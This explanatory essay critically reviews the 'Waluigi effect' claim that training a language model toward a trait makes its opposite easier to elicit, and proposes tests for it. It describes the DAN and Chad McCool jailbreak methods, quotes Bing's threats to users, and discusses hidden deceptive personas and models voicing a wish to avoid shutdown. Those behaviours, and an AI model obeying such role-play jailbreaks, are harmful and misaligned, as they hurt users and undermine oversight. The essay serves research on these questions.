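# Testing the persona inversion hypothesis in language models, and why the evidence is still mostly anecdotal

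## What the hypothesis says

The persona inversion hypothesis holds that training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to show a trait makes the exact opposite trait easier to bring out. Companies train their chatbots to be polite and honest, for example, and if the hypothesis holds, this training also makes it easier to get rude and deceitful behavior from them. The idea is better known as the Waluigi effect, after the evil counterpart of Mario's brother Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games (Fortune, 2023). Its best-known statement is *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023), which appeared on the forum LessWrong in March 2023, weeks after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had startled users with threats and declarations of love.

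P is the trait that developers train into a model, −P is its opposite, and not-P is merely its absence. For a chatbot trained to love croissants, −P is hating them and not-P is having no view. If the chatbot only loses its enthusiasm for croissants, it has moved to not-P, which is not evidence for the hypothesis. A commenter on Nardo's post made the same distinction for skill, saying that incompetence is not-P, while the opposite of a competent helper is a competent deceiver.

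### From text prediction to characters

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this to generate text. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting it to better predict what people wrote. The result is a base model. It will often follow a question with a correct answer because correct answers often follow questions online, but jokes and popular errors often follow them too. One of Nardo's examples is "What's brown and sticky?", which a good predictor completes with "A stick."

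Turning a base model into an assistant can begin with just a prompt, the text the model continues. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the usual prompt, which has a preamble, hidden from the user, introducing a conversation with an assistant, then some sample dialogue and the user's question. The most likely continuation is the reply such an assistant would give. Companies then add post-training, which changes the model itself. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the model's replies, a second model learns to predict those scores, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce replies with high predicted scores.

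Simulator theory, which Shanahan and colleagues credit to the pseudonymous writer janus, holds that a language model has no single voice. It can continue a text as any character who might plausibly be speaking in it, and the conversation narrows the range of characters. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot does not settle on an object; each answer only has to fit the answers before it. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. Similarly, the chatbot does not settle on one character to play. A persona is a consistent character that a model's text expresses (the 2023 sources say "simulacrum"), and at any moment many personas fit the text so far.

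Nardo gives this a rough mathematical form. Each persona s starts with a weight w(s), which comes from the training data and how the model learned from it. After a prompt x, the weight becomes proportional to w(s) × Pr(x | s), where Pr(x | s) is the probability that persona s would have produced x. The model's next-token probabilities are then the weighted average of all the personas' next-token probabilities. A persona drops out only when the text contains something it would almost never have produced.

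In the comments, Nardo asks readers to treat the mathematical vocabulary loosely. A deeper difficulty also came up there, which is that the same set of predictions can be divided into personas in many different ways. Until someone finds a matching structure inside a model, "the opposite persona is in the mix" is only a description of behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether such structures exist, but they reject the popular idea that a misbehaving chatbot has revealed its true self, because in their view the base model has no true voice to reveal.

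Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for Anthropic, which makes Claude, nevertheless restate this picture for current assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They collect a good deal of supporting evidence but say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

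### The definition and the croissant example

The name is slightly older than the post. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect (Artificial Intelligence)* traces it to 20 February 2023, when the Twitter account @kartographien wrote that after RLHF for a property P, it is easier to prompt a chatbot into the exact opposite. The account suggested that RLHF might create a "shadow" assistant beside the intended one, but said it was too early to know. Janus had been making similar remarks that month about DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a popular jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to do what its post-training taught it to refuse. Janus pointed out that a base model can also produce anything, but DAN was specifically a character who did anything in contempt of ChatGPT's rules.

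Nardo's definition covers training in general and does not mention RLHF. According to the definition, after someone trains a model to satisfy a desirable property P, it is easier to elicit "the exact opposite of property P". The definition leaves the comparison unstated, but the natural reading is that it is easier than before the training. This reading also makes the claim informative, because a capable model can play a villain on request whether or not anyone has trained it to be good.

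In the example that accompanies the definition, P is hating croissants. Someone who wants a chatbot with that trait writes a short dialogue as the prompt. Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees that they are terrible and adds "Boo France." Alice tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and Bob replies that a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot like him. The user's question then becomes Alice's next line, and the model writes Bob's reply.

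The exchange could come from a Bob who hates croissants, as most people would expect, or from one who secretly loves them, so both keep some probability. Nardo asks how a reader would interpret it on the first page of a novel. People seldom need to be told what they hate, and Bob's answers are a little too eager. He may live under a regime that dictates what people eat for breakfast and be saying what it wants to hear, in which case he will have joined the uprising by the last chapter. The sincere Bob is the "luigi" and the pretender is the "waluigi", who in this story is more of a rebel than a villain.

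The definition is about training, but the effect in the croissant story comes entirely from a prompt. Nardo treats prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and RLHF as interchangeable ways of pushing a model toward a character. For anyone designing a test, they are different interventions. A prompt stays in the model's context, where Alice's odd insistence can arouse suspicion, whereas a trained model may start each conversation without any such text. Janus had expected the shadow to be strongest when the restrictions are in the prompt.

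Still, the same thing could happen through training. Marks and colleagues argue that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply, and sometimes the most likely such character is one who is pretending. They warn, for instance, that training an assistant to deny having moral status might teach the model to portray one that believes it has moral status and lies about it. This would be a trained version of the secret Bob, but they offer it as a prediction and report no experiment on it.

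### Why the opposite might be close at hand

Nardo offers three reasons, and describes them as one explanation worded three ways. The first is that rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody there has been discussing them, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that there are gangs. When a model that has learned this pattern from its training text sees a new rule, it will give more probability to violations of that rule. The reasoning only requires violations to be more common where such a rule exists than where it doesn't. It fits best when the model sees P as an explicit prohibition, and less well when training rewards polite replies without stating a rule.

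The second reason is about description length. A character can be described as a list of traits, each with a sign and a strength. Nardo's sketch of ChatGPT has polite at +0.8, politically liberal at +0.4, smart at +0.3, deceitful at −0.2 and racist at −0.7. Specifying a complicated concept such as politeness takes many more bits than specifying its sign. If, to use invented numbers, a character has ten traits and each takes 20 bits to pick out plus one for its sign, then describing the character from scratch takes 210 bits, and so does describing its opposite. But once training has supplied the first description, specifying the opposite takes only another bit or two, enough to say that every sign is reversed.

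The arithmetic is correct, but it supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. Reversing every sign in the ChatGPT sketch gives a character that is rude, racist, deceitful and rather stupid, which is not what a jailbreaker wants. Choosing which signs to reverse takes more bits, up to ten in the invented example, though that is still far fewer than 210. A more serious worry is that a character with a short description need not be a probable one. Nardo partly concedes this. According to the post, what matters inside the model is the weight a character has from the start, and Nardo had not yet worked out how that weight relates to description length. The saving also depends on the trait being hard to locate in the first place, and rudeness is so common on the internet that a base model can locate it with little help.

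The third reason comes from storytelling. Stories pair their heroes with opposites, so a description of the hero lets a reader guess the villain. *101 Dalmatians* first introduces Roger and Anita, who love dogs, live simply and want a family, and then Cruella De Vil, who is cruel, greedy and childless and hates dogs. But Cruella is a separate person, and Roger and Anita stay kind to the end. Explaining a chatbot that itself turns nasty requires a different plot, in which the hero was a villain from the beginning. *Waluigi Effect*, a LessWrong wiki entry, lists that plot ("Evil All Along") among the likely causes.

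The three reasons are less alike than they look. In the first, the character who displays P is concealing −P. In the second, −P is close to P in a space of descriptions. In the third, −P is a trait of another character in the story. An experiment could support any one of these reasons without providing evidence for or against the other two.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) made the only attempt at a proof, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They use the P and −P definition and treat a model's output as a weighted blend of the probabilities from several components, with weights that sum to one. They raise the weight of a benevolent component, Luigi, and require the blended output to stay almost unchanged. Something must then offset the increase, and components opposed to Luigi can do this by gaining weight, which is the Waluigi effect in this setting.

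But Luigi's allies can lose weight instead, which also cancels the push. The paper also gives a version with a single Waluigi, in which every other component keeps or gains weight and Waluigi must therefore gain too. Those conditions cannot all hold, because if the weights sum to one, Luigi gains weight and the remaining components lose none, then Waluigi must lose weight. The requirement that the output barely change also fits training poorly, since training is meant to change the output. Lee and colleagues call the analysis a theoretical baseline and make no claim about any particular model.

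### Three claims under one name

The name's meaning loosened as it spread. Know Your Meme describes a theory that training an AI to do something raises the odds of its doing the opposite, and adds that people use prompt injections, a kind of jailbreak, to induce the effect in chatbots. The LessWrong wiki entry says the effect is that users can easily prompt a model to switch to a "diametrically-opposite personality", and that most jailbreaks are examples. This definition no longer includes the comparison with the model before training, so almost any successful jailbreak confirms it. Nardo's post contains three separate claims.

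Claim (a), the definition, is that training a model toward P makes −P easier to elicit. A trait is easier to elicit when the model needs less prompting or further training to show it at a set rate. To test the claim, a researcher has to measure how much prompting or training −P requires in the same model before and after training toward P. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes a related claim, that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for someone else to realign it with opposing ones.

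Claim (b) is that conversations drift to the opposite persona and stay there. Nardo calls the waluigis "attractor states" of the model because one outburst in favour of croissants rules out a Bob who sincerely hates them, while no remark against croissants rules out a Bob who is only pretending to. The support came from transcripts of the Bing chatbot, and Nardo conceded in the comments that the transitions "aren't inevitable". An experiment should measure a flip rate, the chance per conversational step of moving from P to −P, and a recovery rate, the chance of moving back. Neither measurement requires training a model toward P, so a base model with the croissant prompt would do for a first experiment.

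Claim (c) concerns RLHF, which on Nardo's view fails to remove deceptive waluigis and may strengthen them. A persona that loves croissants but pretends to hate them gives the same replies as one that sincerely hates them, so it earns the same scores. One commenter replied that this explains only why RLHF would fail to remove the pretender, since equal scores would leave its share unchanged. For RLHF to strengthen the pretender, it would have to shape replies during training and gain more from the scores than the sincere persona does, and the commenter asked how that could happen. Nardo answered by describing personas that watch others die for misbehaving and learn to hide, but conceded that readers could probably ignore this description if it couldn't be translated into how networks actually learn. Testing whether RLHF strengthens a deceptive persona or only fails to remove it therefore requires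 measurements from before and after RLHF.

Evidence can support one of these claims without supporting the others. A model might flip to −P after a shorter prompt than before but flip back at the next polite message, which would support (a) and count against (b). An opposite persona might survive RLHF but be no easier to reach than it was in the base model, which would support the weaker half of (c) but not (a). Even if −P clearly became easier to elicit, at least three rival explanations would have to be ruled out: ordinary vulnerability to jailbreaks, a return to the base model's behaviour, and a general shift toward many kinds of bad behaviour with no particular connection to P.

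## What the original evidence was worth

Nardo cited four kinds of evidence for the hypothesis: transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, jailbreaks of OpenAI's ChatGPT, an Anthropic paper that compared models with more and less RLHF, and remarks by janus about models that get stuck in one kind of output. Testing claim (a) requires comparing models before and after training. Only the Anthropic paper did this, and the traits it measured were not opposites of those the training aimed for.

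### The Bing transcripts

Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited group of testers in February 2023. The testers soon found out that the chatbot's internal name was Sydney and posted screenshots of it quarrelling with them. Nardo relied on a collection of these screenshots, Evan Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). In one, a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing insisted the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user." Another user had published Bing's confidential rules on Twitter. Bing, which could search the web, found out and told the user, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When a third user pointed out that Bing was vulnerable to prompt injection, Bing started calling the user its enemy.

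Hubinger accepted only cases with screenshots. He could not be certain that all of them were real, but they shared habits, such as heavy repetition, that he thought would be hard for a person to fake. There is little reason to doubt that Bing behaved this way, but there is doubt about the pattern Nardo saw in the collection, in which Bing often turned from polite to rude and never from rude to polite. A one-way turn would support claim (b), that the opposite persona stays once it has appeared, but not claim (a), because nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could talk to the same model before post-training.

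The most famous Bing conversation does not fit the one-way pattern well. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (The New York Times, 2023), technology columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour exchange in which Bing said it wanted to break its rules and become human, declared that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. Near the end, in a passage reproduced in Friendly Letter's *A Columnist Meets An AI Chatbot Stalker*, Roose asked for help buying a rake, to see whether Bing could still act as a search engine. Bing gave him a list of things to consider and some links, then went back to asking for his love. It had therefore returned to its normal behaviour for at least one reply, two weeks before Nardo wrote that this never happened. Its almost immediate relapse is some support for the idea that the other persona was still easy to trigger, but one transcript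 can't show how often Bing recovered or relapsed.

Roose had also brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the hidden, repressed part of a person, and asked Bing what its own was like. A model that describes its dark side when asked is following the conversation. A sullen or obstructive chatbot would be the opposite of a helpful search assistant, but one that begs for love is not obviously so. If threats, sulking and infatuation all count as −P, then almost any strange behaviour does.

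Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive, or let users provoke it into an unintended tone. It said that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft had an obvious interest in calling the problem rare and partly the users' doing, and mirroring doesn't explain very well how a request for cinema times became a quarrel. But it could explain why a quarrel continued once it had begun. All the earlier messages stay in the model's context, so after five angry exchanges a good text predictor will predict a sixth, even if no rude persona was present at the start.

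If Bing was mirroring the user's tone, a few friendly messages should calm it down, but they should make little difference if the polite persona had gone for good. One commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* proposed a similar test, in which the user would congratulate Bing on fooling its creators with its prickly act and then carry on as friends. Nardo granted that some polite personas might only be pretending to be rude, but guessed that they had very little weight.

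### ChatGPT as a comparison

ChatGPT had far more users than Bing in February 2023, and they were just as eager to post its failures, but it seldom threatened anyone. So Bing really did behave differently, but it also differed from ChatGPT in several other ways, which makes the cause hard to identify. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT at the time. Bing could also search the web and read what people had written about it, and it had its own hidden prompt and post-training.

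In a comment on Nardo's post, Arthur Conmy wrote that he thought the case for the hypothesis rested mostly on Bing, whose behaviour could be explained by bad fine-tuning even if training has no general tendency to produce the opposite of what was intended. He saw ChatGPT as evidence against the hypothesis, since fine-tuning seemed to have made it more resistant to hostile prompts. Hubinger had also taken his own examples as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had done the fine-tuning badly, though he raised the possibility that such failures are harder to remove from larger models.

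Another commenter, cfoster0, mentioned a popular rumour that Bing had gone through less RLHF than ChatGPT, or none. If that was right, the chatbot with less training toward good behaviour was the one that turned nasty, which is the reverse of what we would expect under claim (a). It would also undermine Nardo's suggestion that RLHF had made Bing worse. But this was only a rumour, and the two products differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

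### What a feed of screenshots can show

A screenshot can prove that a chatbot is capable of some behaviour, but it is very weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. Microsoft's follow-up post, *Updates to Chat*, reported that only about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages. Suppose, using invented numbers for the rest of the example, that testers hold a million conversations, so that about 10,000 are that long, and that Bing turns hostile in one in every hundred of the long conversations and in none of the others. That makes 100 hostile conversations, or one in 10,000. If half of the people who have one post it, 50 reach Twitter. If one in 100,000 of the people with an ordinary conversation post theirs, that adds about 10. Five out of every six posted conversations are then hostile, although 99.99% of all conversations went fine.

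Selection can also make a temporary change look permanent. Suppose Bing would calm down within a few messages in 80 of those 100 hostile conversations if they continued. People who post screenshots usually choose the worst reply and leave out what came next. Others close the window as soon as Bing insults them, before it can recover. Even a large collection might therefore show no recoveries. To measure the recovery rate, a researcher would have to take every conversation in which the model turned hostile, including the dull ones, and continue each for the same number of messages.

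Screenshots also affected what people tried next. Roose told the podcast host Derek Thompson, in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), that he started his conversation because he had seen screenshots of people testing Bing's limits. More people looked for striking examples after seeing others, so the share of conversations that tested those limits probably grew as the story spread.

Hubinger picked cases where Bing departed from what its makers presumably wanted, and he never meant them to be a sample. When one reader complained that threats were heavily overrepresented compared with invented sources, a more mundane failure, Hubinger replied that hostility toward customers was surely the more serious problem. That is a sensible way to choose examples for a warning about a product. But the collection can't support Nardo's claim that Bing never switched back, because that claim relies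 on the absence of such cases from the collection. A commenter on Nardo's post who had never seen a chatbot flip early in a conversation suspected that the reported cases were cherry-picked.

In mid-February, before Nardo's post appeared, Microsoft limited Bing to five exchanges per session, and Bing cleared its context between sessions. For a while, nobody outside the company could collect transcripts long enough to show whether a hostile Bing stayed hostile for the next twenty messages.

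### The jailbreaks

Nardo's second kind of evidence was that users could jailbreak ChatGPT into playing rebels. DAN was the best-known of these characters until OpenAI blocked the prompt, and Nardo called it "the perfect waluigi". On 2 March 2023, Nardo also wrote a new jailbreak for the post. It cast the chatbot as Chad McCool, a character in a story about resistance to a tyranny, and got it to produce pseudo-scientific racist claims that OpenAI had tried to block. Nardo later said that this was the first version tried, and that getting the forbidden text took almost no effort once the character appeared.

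These results show that the model could still produce the text after post-training, but not that post-training had made the text easier to elicit. A base model has no refusals to get around, and it will continue a racist pamphlet if its prompt looks like the start of one. A user needs a jailbreak only because training has made the behaviour harder to elicit, so on the face of it a successful jailbreak suggests that training worked, though not completely. For jailbreaks to support claim (a), someone would have to show that the rebel took less prompting after post-training than before, and neither DAN nor Chad McCool came with a measurement from the base model.

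DAN is also a poor example of reversing a trained character with only a bit or two of information, because the DAN prompt was long and described the character the user wanted in detail. A better test would be to give a very short instruction to be the opposite to models with and without the training.

For Chad McCool, the missing comparison was the same request in a story with no rebels and no hidden loyalties, which Nardo did not report trying. The method was to treat the chatbot the way stories treat a secret rebel, and because this came from simulator theory, Nardo took its success as good evidence that the theory explains the effect. But any fictional setting might loosen a chatbot's refusals. Nardo's own advice to other users, that the forbidden behaviour must be "part of the plot", would apply equally well to a heist story in which the chatbot plays an honest locksmith.

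Conmy also objected that Nardo had not separated the effect from ordinary gains in ability. A more capable model understands more unusual prompts, including a long story that disguises a request, so these jailbreaks might work better on newer models even if nothing like an opposite persona exists. Comparing an older chatbot with a newer one cannot rule this out, since both training and ability have changed.

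### Two attempts to repeat the result

Two readers reported trying the Chad McCool prompt. MadHatter used Nardo's exact wording and got instructions for hotwiring a car, but the chatbot refused when MadHatter added more story and asked for other forbidden material. MadHatter suggested that OpenAI might have patched the weakness or that the new prompt might not have been good enough. Aaron Scher got one harmful reply from ChatGPT, but it went back to behaving well after further requests. Scher said the test was not rigorous, thought the Bing transcripts were mixed evidence, and doubted that either chatbot stayed in its rebellious state.

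Both attempts fit Nardo's claim that the jailbreak could work, but not the claim that the rebellious persona stays once it appears. If the first harmful reply had eliminated the well-behaved persona, the second request should have succeeded more easily than the first.

Nardo said that a prompt MadHatter shared had failed because it made a character prove his loyalty twice on the same page, which seldom happens in real fiction, so the model had less reason to treat the text as an ordinary story. This might be true, and someone could test it by varying how conventional the story is. But Nardo offered the explanation only after the prompt had failed, and said the intuition was hard to explain because language models are so "vibe-based". Nardo asked Scher why he supposed that the refusal came from the good persona, when it might have come from a deceptive bad one. Scher admitted to having no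 very strong reasons.

The rebel may be hiding when the chatbot refuses, as Nardo suggested, but a refusal still counts against the hypothesis because it lowers the chance that the rebel is in control. Suppose that chance is 50% after the first harmful reply. The rebel would comply with the next harmful request 60% of the time, and the assistant, if it has returned, would comply 10% of the time. A refusal then has a 40% chance if the rebel is in control and a 90% chance if the assistant is. If the chatbot refuses, the chance that the rebel is in control falls from 50% to about 31%.

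The refusal would leave the 50% unchanged only if the rebel refused exactly as often as the assistant. But then the rebel would also comply exactly as often, so a harmful reply would not be evidence of his presence. So Nardo could not count the harmful replies as evidence for the hypothesis and give the refusals no weight.

Personas that pretend to be other personas make this worse. When a reader pointed out that good characters in fiction sometimes pretend to be bad, Nardo agreed that the mixture would contain double agents, triple agents and so on. With enough layers, every possible reply fits some persona. Nardo did claim that a good character posing as a rebel would still hand over forbidden information, which an experiment could check. To make the rest of the account testable, a proponent would have to say, before seeing any replies, how often a hidden −P persona complies and under what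 conditions it stops hiding.

### Perez et al. and the effect of more RLHF

The evidence for claim (c), that RLHF preserves or strengthens hidden personas, came mainly from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They used language models to write 154 sets of test questions and had people check a sample for quality. Many of the sets dealt with a single attitude or goal. A typical question asks whether the model would say a given statement, such as one expressing a wish to avoid being shut down. The score is how often the model picks the answer that matches the attitude or goal being tested. Perez and colleagues ran these tests on models of different sizes and after different amounts of RLHF, including none.

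They found that larger models more often repeated a user's own opinions back to the user, and more often said they wanted to acquire resources and preserve their goals. More RLHF led models to express stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, and a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. According to the summary Nardo quoted, models also showed signs of knowing they are language models and of being willing to coordinate with other AIs, and most of these measures rose with both model size and RLHF.

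This was the best-designed evidence in the post because it compared models before and after training, but it is a poor fit for the hypothesis. Anthropic was training its models to be helpful assistants, so an inverted model would obstruct or mislead people. Wanting to stay switched on is not the opposite of helpfulness, and an assistant that cares about helping has an obvious reason to want it. The tests would have had to show that training against a trait made it stronger to find an inversion. Where a measure rises with model size even before RLHF, greater ability is a plausible cause of at least part of the effect.

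The tests also measured a model's answers to direct questions. In the work by Perez and colleagues, the models under test saw only the questions. The trait descriptions, which Nardo described as prompts for summoning a character with the trait, went to the models that wrote the questions. The results therefore concern default behaviour, while the hypothesis concerns how easily a user can bring out other behaviour. A model might become more polite by default and also easier to turn rude, and an average score on direct questions would detect only the first change.

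In the comments, Nardo went further and told cfoster0 that the paper shows RLHF making personas more deceptive. The quoted summary lists traits that Hubinger and others had suggested were prerequisites for deception, but it doesn't report deception itself.

### What could strengthen a hidden persona

cfoster0 objected that equal scores cannot strengthen a hidden persona, and imagined one that acts like the good assistant until one day it defects and rants about toaster ovens. That persona's replies would also earn excellent scores during training, yet nobody worries that RLHF is producing such personas. Nardo's story about personas that learn to hide did not answer this objection.

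Nardo also drew on janus's remarks about mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer each time, such as the same "random" number. Nardo suggested that RLHF makes models more likely to fall into such states and less likely to leave them, and that opposite personas are among these states. But cfoster0 pointed out that the models in janus's post had not been through RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned the main one, text-davinci-002, on examples that people rated highly, without reinforcement learning.

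Even solid evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse would not show which state a model collapses into. A chatbot that gives the same polite refusal to every awkward question has also collapsed, in the direction its developers wanted. Nardo was unsure how closely the two phenomena were related and included the remark "for completeness".

This exchange reflected a more basic disagreement about whether RLHF makes a model a less faithful simulator. Some people had argued that it does. If so, and if opposite personas appear because the model is faithfully simulating stories, RLHF should weaken the effect. Nardo did not accept that RLHF changes models in this way, and neither side had measurements. Nardo's post still concluded that, if the theory is correct, RLHF is an "irreparably inadequate" solution to alignment. cfoster0 thought this was far too strong a claim for the observations behind it.

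### What stood in the way of a decisive test

One reader of the post asked whether RLHF-trained GPT behaves more like a waluigi than raw GPT does. Another, Conmy, wanted blind tests with predictions registered in advance. Some readers began experiments within weeks. *Early Results: Do LLMs complete false equations with false equations?*, a LessWrong post from the end of March 2023 that links to Nardo's, examined a question close to claim (b), whether a model that sees errors in its context will go on making them. This question is much easier to study than claim (a) because it requires no training.

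Claim (a) was hard to test at first because outsiders could chat with Bing and ChatGPT but could not download either model or train it further, and they had no matching version from before post-training. Lack of access is a weaker explanation for why the evidence remained mostly anecdotal after July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat model. Anyone with enough computing power could then compare the two or train the base model on a single trait.

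By then the vagueness of the claim was the bigger obstacle. Nardo had not specified which traits have opposites, how to measure ease of elicitation, or how large an increase would count. Defenders of the claim could explain away a null result for politeness by saying that politeness was the wrong trait or that the rude persona was hiding, and skeptics could dismiss a positive result as just a jailbreak. Neither result would have persuaded many people, so the experiment was unattractive to run. From 2025 much of the attention went to a related finding, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. That work came with code, quantitative results and open models. But those experiments train a model toward bad behaviour, whereas claim (a) is about what happens when the training is toward good behaviour.

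Testing has also become harder because the Sydney transcripts and the Waluigi post are now part of the internet text from which new models learn. A commenter complained in 2023 that the training data was already "infected with Sydney". Another reported that Bing, after reading about the Waluigi effect online, could write prompts for producing its own rebellious twin. If a newer chatbot acts like a resentful captive when someone asks for its opposite, it may be imitating stories about chatbots from its training data. A trait such as liking croissants, which doesn't appear in such stories outside Nardo's example, would make a cleaner test than politeness or obedience.

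## Turning the claim into predictions that can fail

Nardo's post left open which traits have opposites and how to measure ease of elicitation. A researcher testing claim (a) has to settle both before running the experiment.

### Choosing an opposite

Nardo's definition refers to the exact opposite of a property, but many properties have several opposites and some have none. The opposite of a loyal employee might be a saboteur, a whistleblower or someone who does as little work as possible. A model can stop answering in English, but no particular behaviour is the opposite of doing so. Since a language model learns about opposites from human writing, it can at most have learned what people usually treat as opposites.

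Before the experiment, a researcher can ask people who don't know the hypothesis to name the opposite of each candidate trait, then test the hypothesis on the traits where most of them agree. They would probably agree on the opposite of loving croissants but not on the opposite of loyalty. Traits without an agreed opposite can serve as controls. If training a model to answer in English, which has no clear opposite, makes it just as erratic as training it to hate croissants, an opposite persona is unlikely to be the cause.

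The scale also needs a neutral point. *CounterPersona* (2026), which proposes a defence against copying someone's persona without permission, gives a worked example of a full inversion. A model estimates a person's value on each of 16 personality dimensions and sets the target to one minus that value. Someone with a volatility of 0, a withdrawal of 0 and a compassion of 1 becomes a moody recluse who is indifferent to other people. The procedure is repeatable, but turning a 0 into a 1 only makes sense if 0 means the opposite of moodiness and not just a lack of it. Nardo's scale from −1 to +1 distinguishes the two, because a trait at 0 stays at 0 when every sign is reversed.

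For some traits the neutral point is obvious. A model that merely loses its accuracy on two-option questions will guess and be right about half the time. To be wrong nine times out of ten, it has to identify the right answers and avoid them.

A low score on P is not enough to establish −P. An introvert and a program that denies having a personality can both score low on extraversion, but only the introvert is an example of −P. *Personality Vector* (2025) describes an attempt to reverse personality traits by arithmetic on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Subtracting the change associated with a high level of a trait lowered the model's score for that trait on a questionnaire. But the replies also contained disclaimers that an AI has no feelings, and the researchers suspected that the subtraction had damaged the model's ability to hold a natural conversation.

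### What "easier" has to include

Nardo's argument about description length can be stated formally by defining a character's description length in bits as −log₂ of its weight in the model, so a character with a weight of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. The claim is that a −P character takes far fewer bits to specify once someone has specified P than it does from scratch. This is stronger than the definition, which only requires −P to become easier, so a researcher should state how large a reduction would count.

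The formula can also be true when the definition is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eliciting a croissant-lover (−P) takes 10 bits in a model without the training. After developers train the model to hate croissants, specifying "the opposite of that" takes only 3 bits. But the same training has taught the model to stick to its opinion, and a user must also overcome this. If that takes 4 bits, the total is 7 and the training has made −P easier to elicit. If it takes 9, the total is 12 and −P has become harder to elicit, even though specifying the opposite still takes only 3 bits.

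Nardo remarked that the forbidden text took almost no effort once Chad McCool had appeared, but that is only the second part of the user's effort. The total should also include Chad's whole story. It should leave out the developers' effort in specifying P, because the user doesn't have to do that work. If a trait as common as rudeness takes only 2 bits to specify from scratch, politeness training can't reduce the user's effort by more than those 2 bits.

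A series of increasingly detailed prompts is a workable substitute for directly measuring how hard a trait is to elicit, which nobody can do. The first prompt has no instruction, the next might be "be rude", and the last is a page describing a rude character in detail. The elicitation cost is the position of the first prompt at which the model shows −P in, say, half of its replies. The researcher uses the same series before and after training toward P, and every word that helps to overcome P counts toward it. A similar series could use further training or changes to the model's activations instead of prompts, as long as both models get the same one.

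Two of the three outcomes worth measuring are how hard it is to elicit −P and how often the model shows −P in response to ordinary requests (the spontaneous rate). Claim (a) is about the first, so it could hold even if training cut spontaneous rudeness from 2% of replies to 0.1%.

The third outcome is competence at −P. Opposite personas could take up a larger share of a model's possible characters without being more skilled, or be more skilled while taking up a smaller share. Nardo's three reasons mainly concern the share. For instance, a story with a very virtuous hero needn't have a very capable villain.

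In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured something close to competence. They asked 18 model configurations to act as 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains, and had model judges deduct points whenever a character's words or actions contradicted its description. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a battle of wits between two manipulative rulers into a shouting match.

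If Yi and colleagues are right to blame safety training, then training models to be honest has made them worse at playing deceivers, the reverse of an inversion effect on competence. But they compared only finished assistants and tested no model before its safety training, so they can't rule out that villains may simply be harder to play. Their figures also complicate the explanation. Among villains, the 23 described as loyal lost more points on average (3.74) than the 181 described as cruel (3.33), although loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training.

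How competently a model plays a trait also depends on the method used to elicit it. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that directly changing a model's activations produced carelessness and antagonism very successfully, with scores of 4.80 and 4.75, compared with 4.46 for dependability. A model that plays a villain poorly when asked may therefore still be able to play one convincingly, so a comparison across training has to use the same method throughout.

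### What the rival explanations predict

If −P becomes more common or easier to elicit, at least five explanations are possible. The table gives the simplest version of each. A general misalignment direction is a direction in a model's internal activations that raises or lowers many kinds of bad behaviour together.

| Explanation | −P | Not-P | Unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent opposite persona | Easier to elicit than before training toward P | Little change; a model that loses P tends to go past neutral | Little change |
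| Ordinary jailbreak vulnerability | Appears when a prompt asks for it, but costs no less than before the training | Appears about as readily when a prompt asks for it | The same prompts also bring out other forbidden behaviour |
| General misalignment direction | More common only if −P is a bad trait | No particular change | Bad traits of many kinds become more common; neutral traits stay the same |
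| Return to base-model behaviour | Goes back to the base model's level and no further | More common wherever the base model was neutral | Other trained traits also fade |
| Greater capability | Easier to elicit and better performed | Easier to elicit on request | Every character becomes easier to elicit, including P |

Liking croissants is morally neutral, so if a model trained to hate them becomes easier to turn into an enthusiast, a general misalignment direction can't explain it. To rule out a return to base-model behaviour, −P has to become easier to elicit than in the base model, or appear more often than it did there under the same prompts. A model that praised croissants in 30% of its replies before training, 1% after training and 30% after a jailbreak has only returned to its original rate.

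Greater capability is harder to rule out because it would also make −P easier to elicit. Researchers can control for it by measuring unrelated characters that were equally hard to elicit before the training. If −P becomes easier to elicit by three rungs of the ladder and those characters by two, an opposite persona can explain at most one rung. This subtraction also helps when several explanations are partly true, as they may well be.

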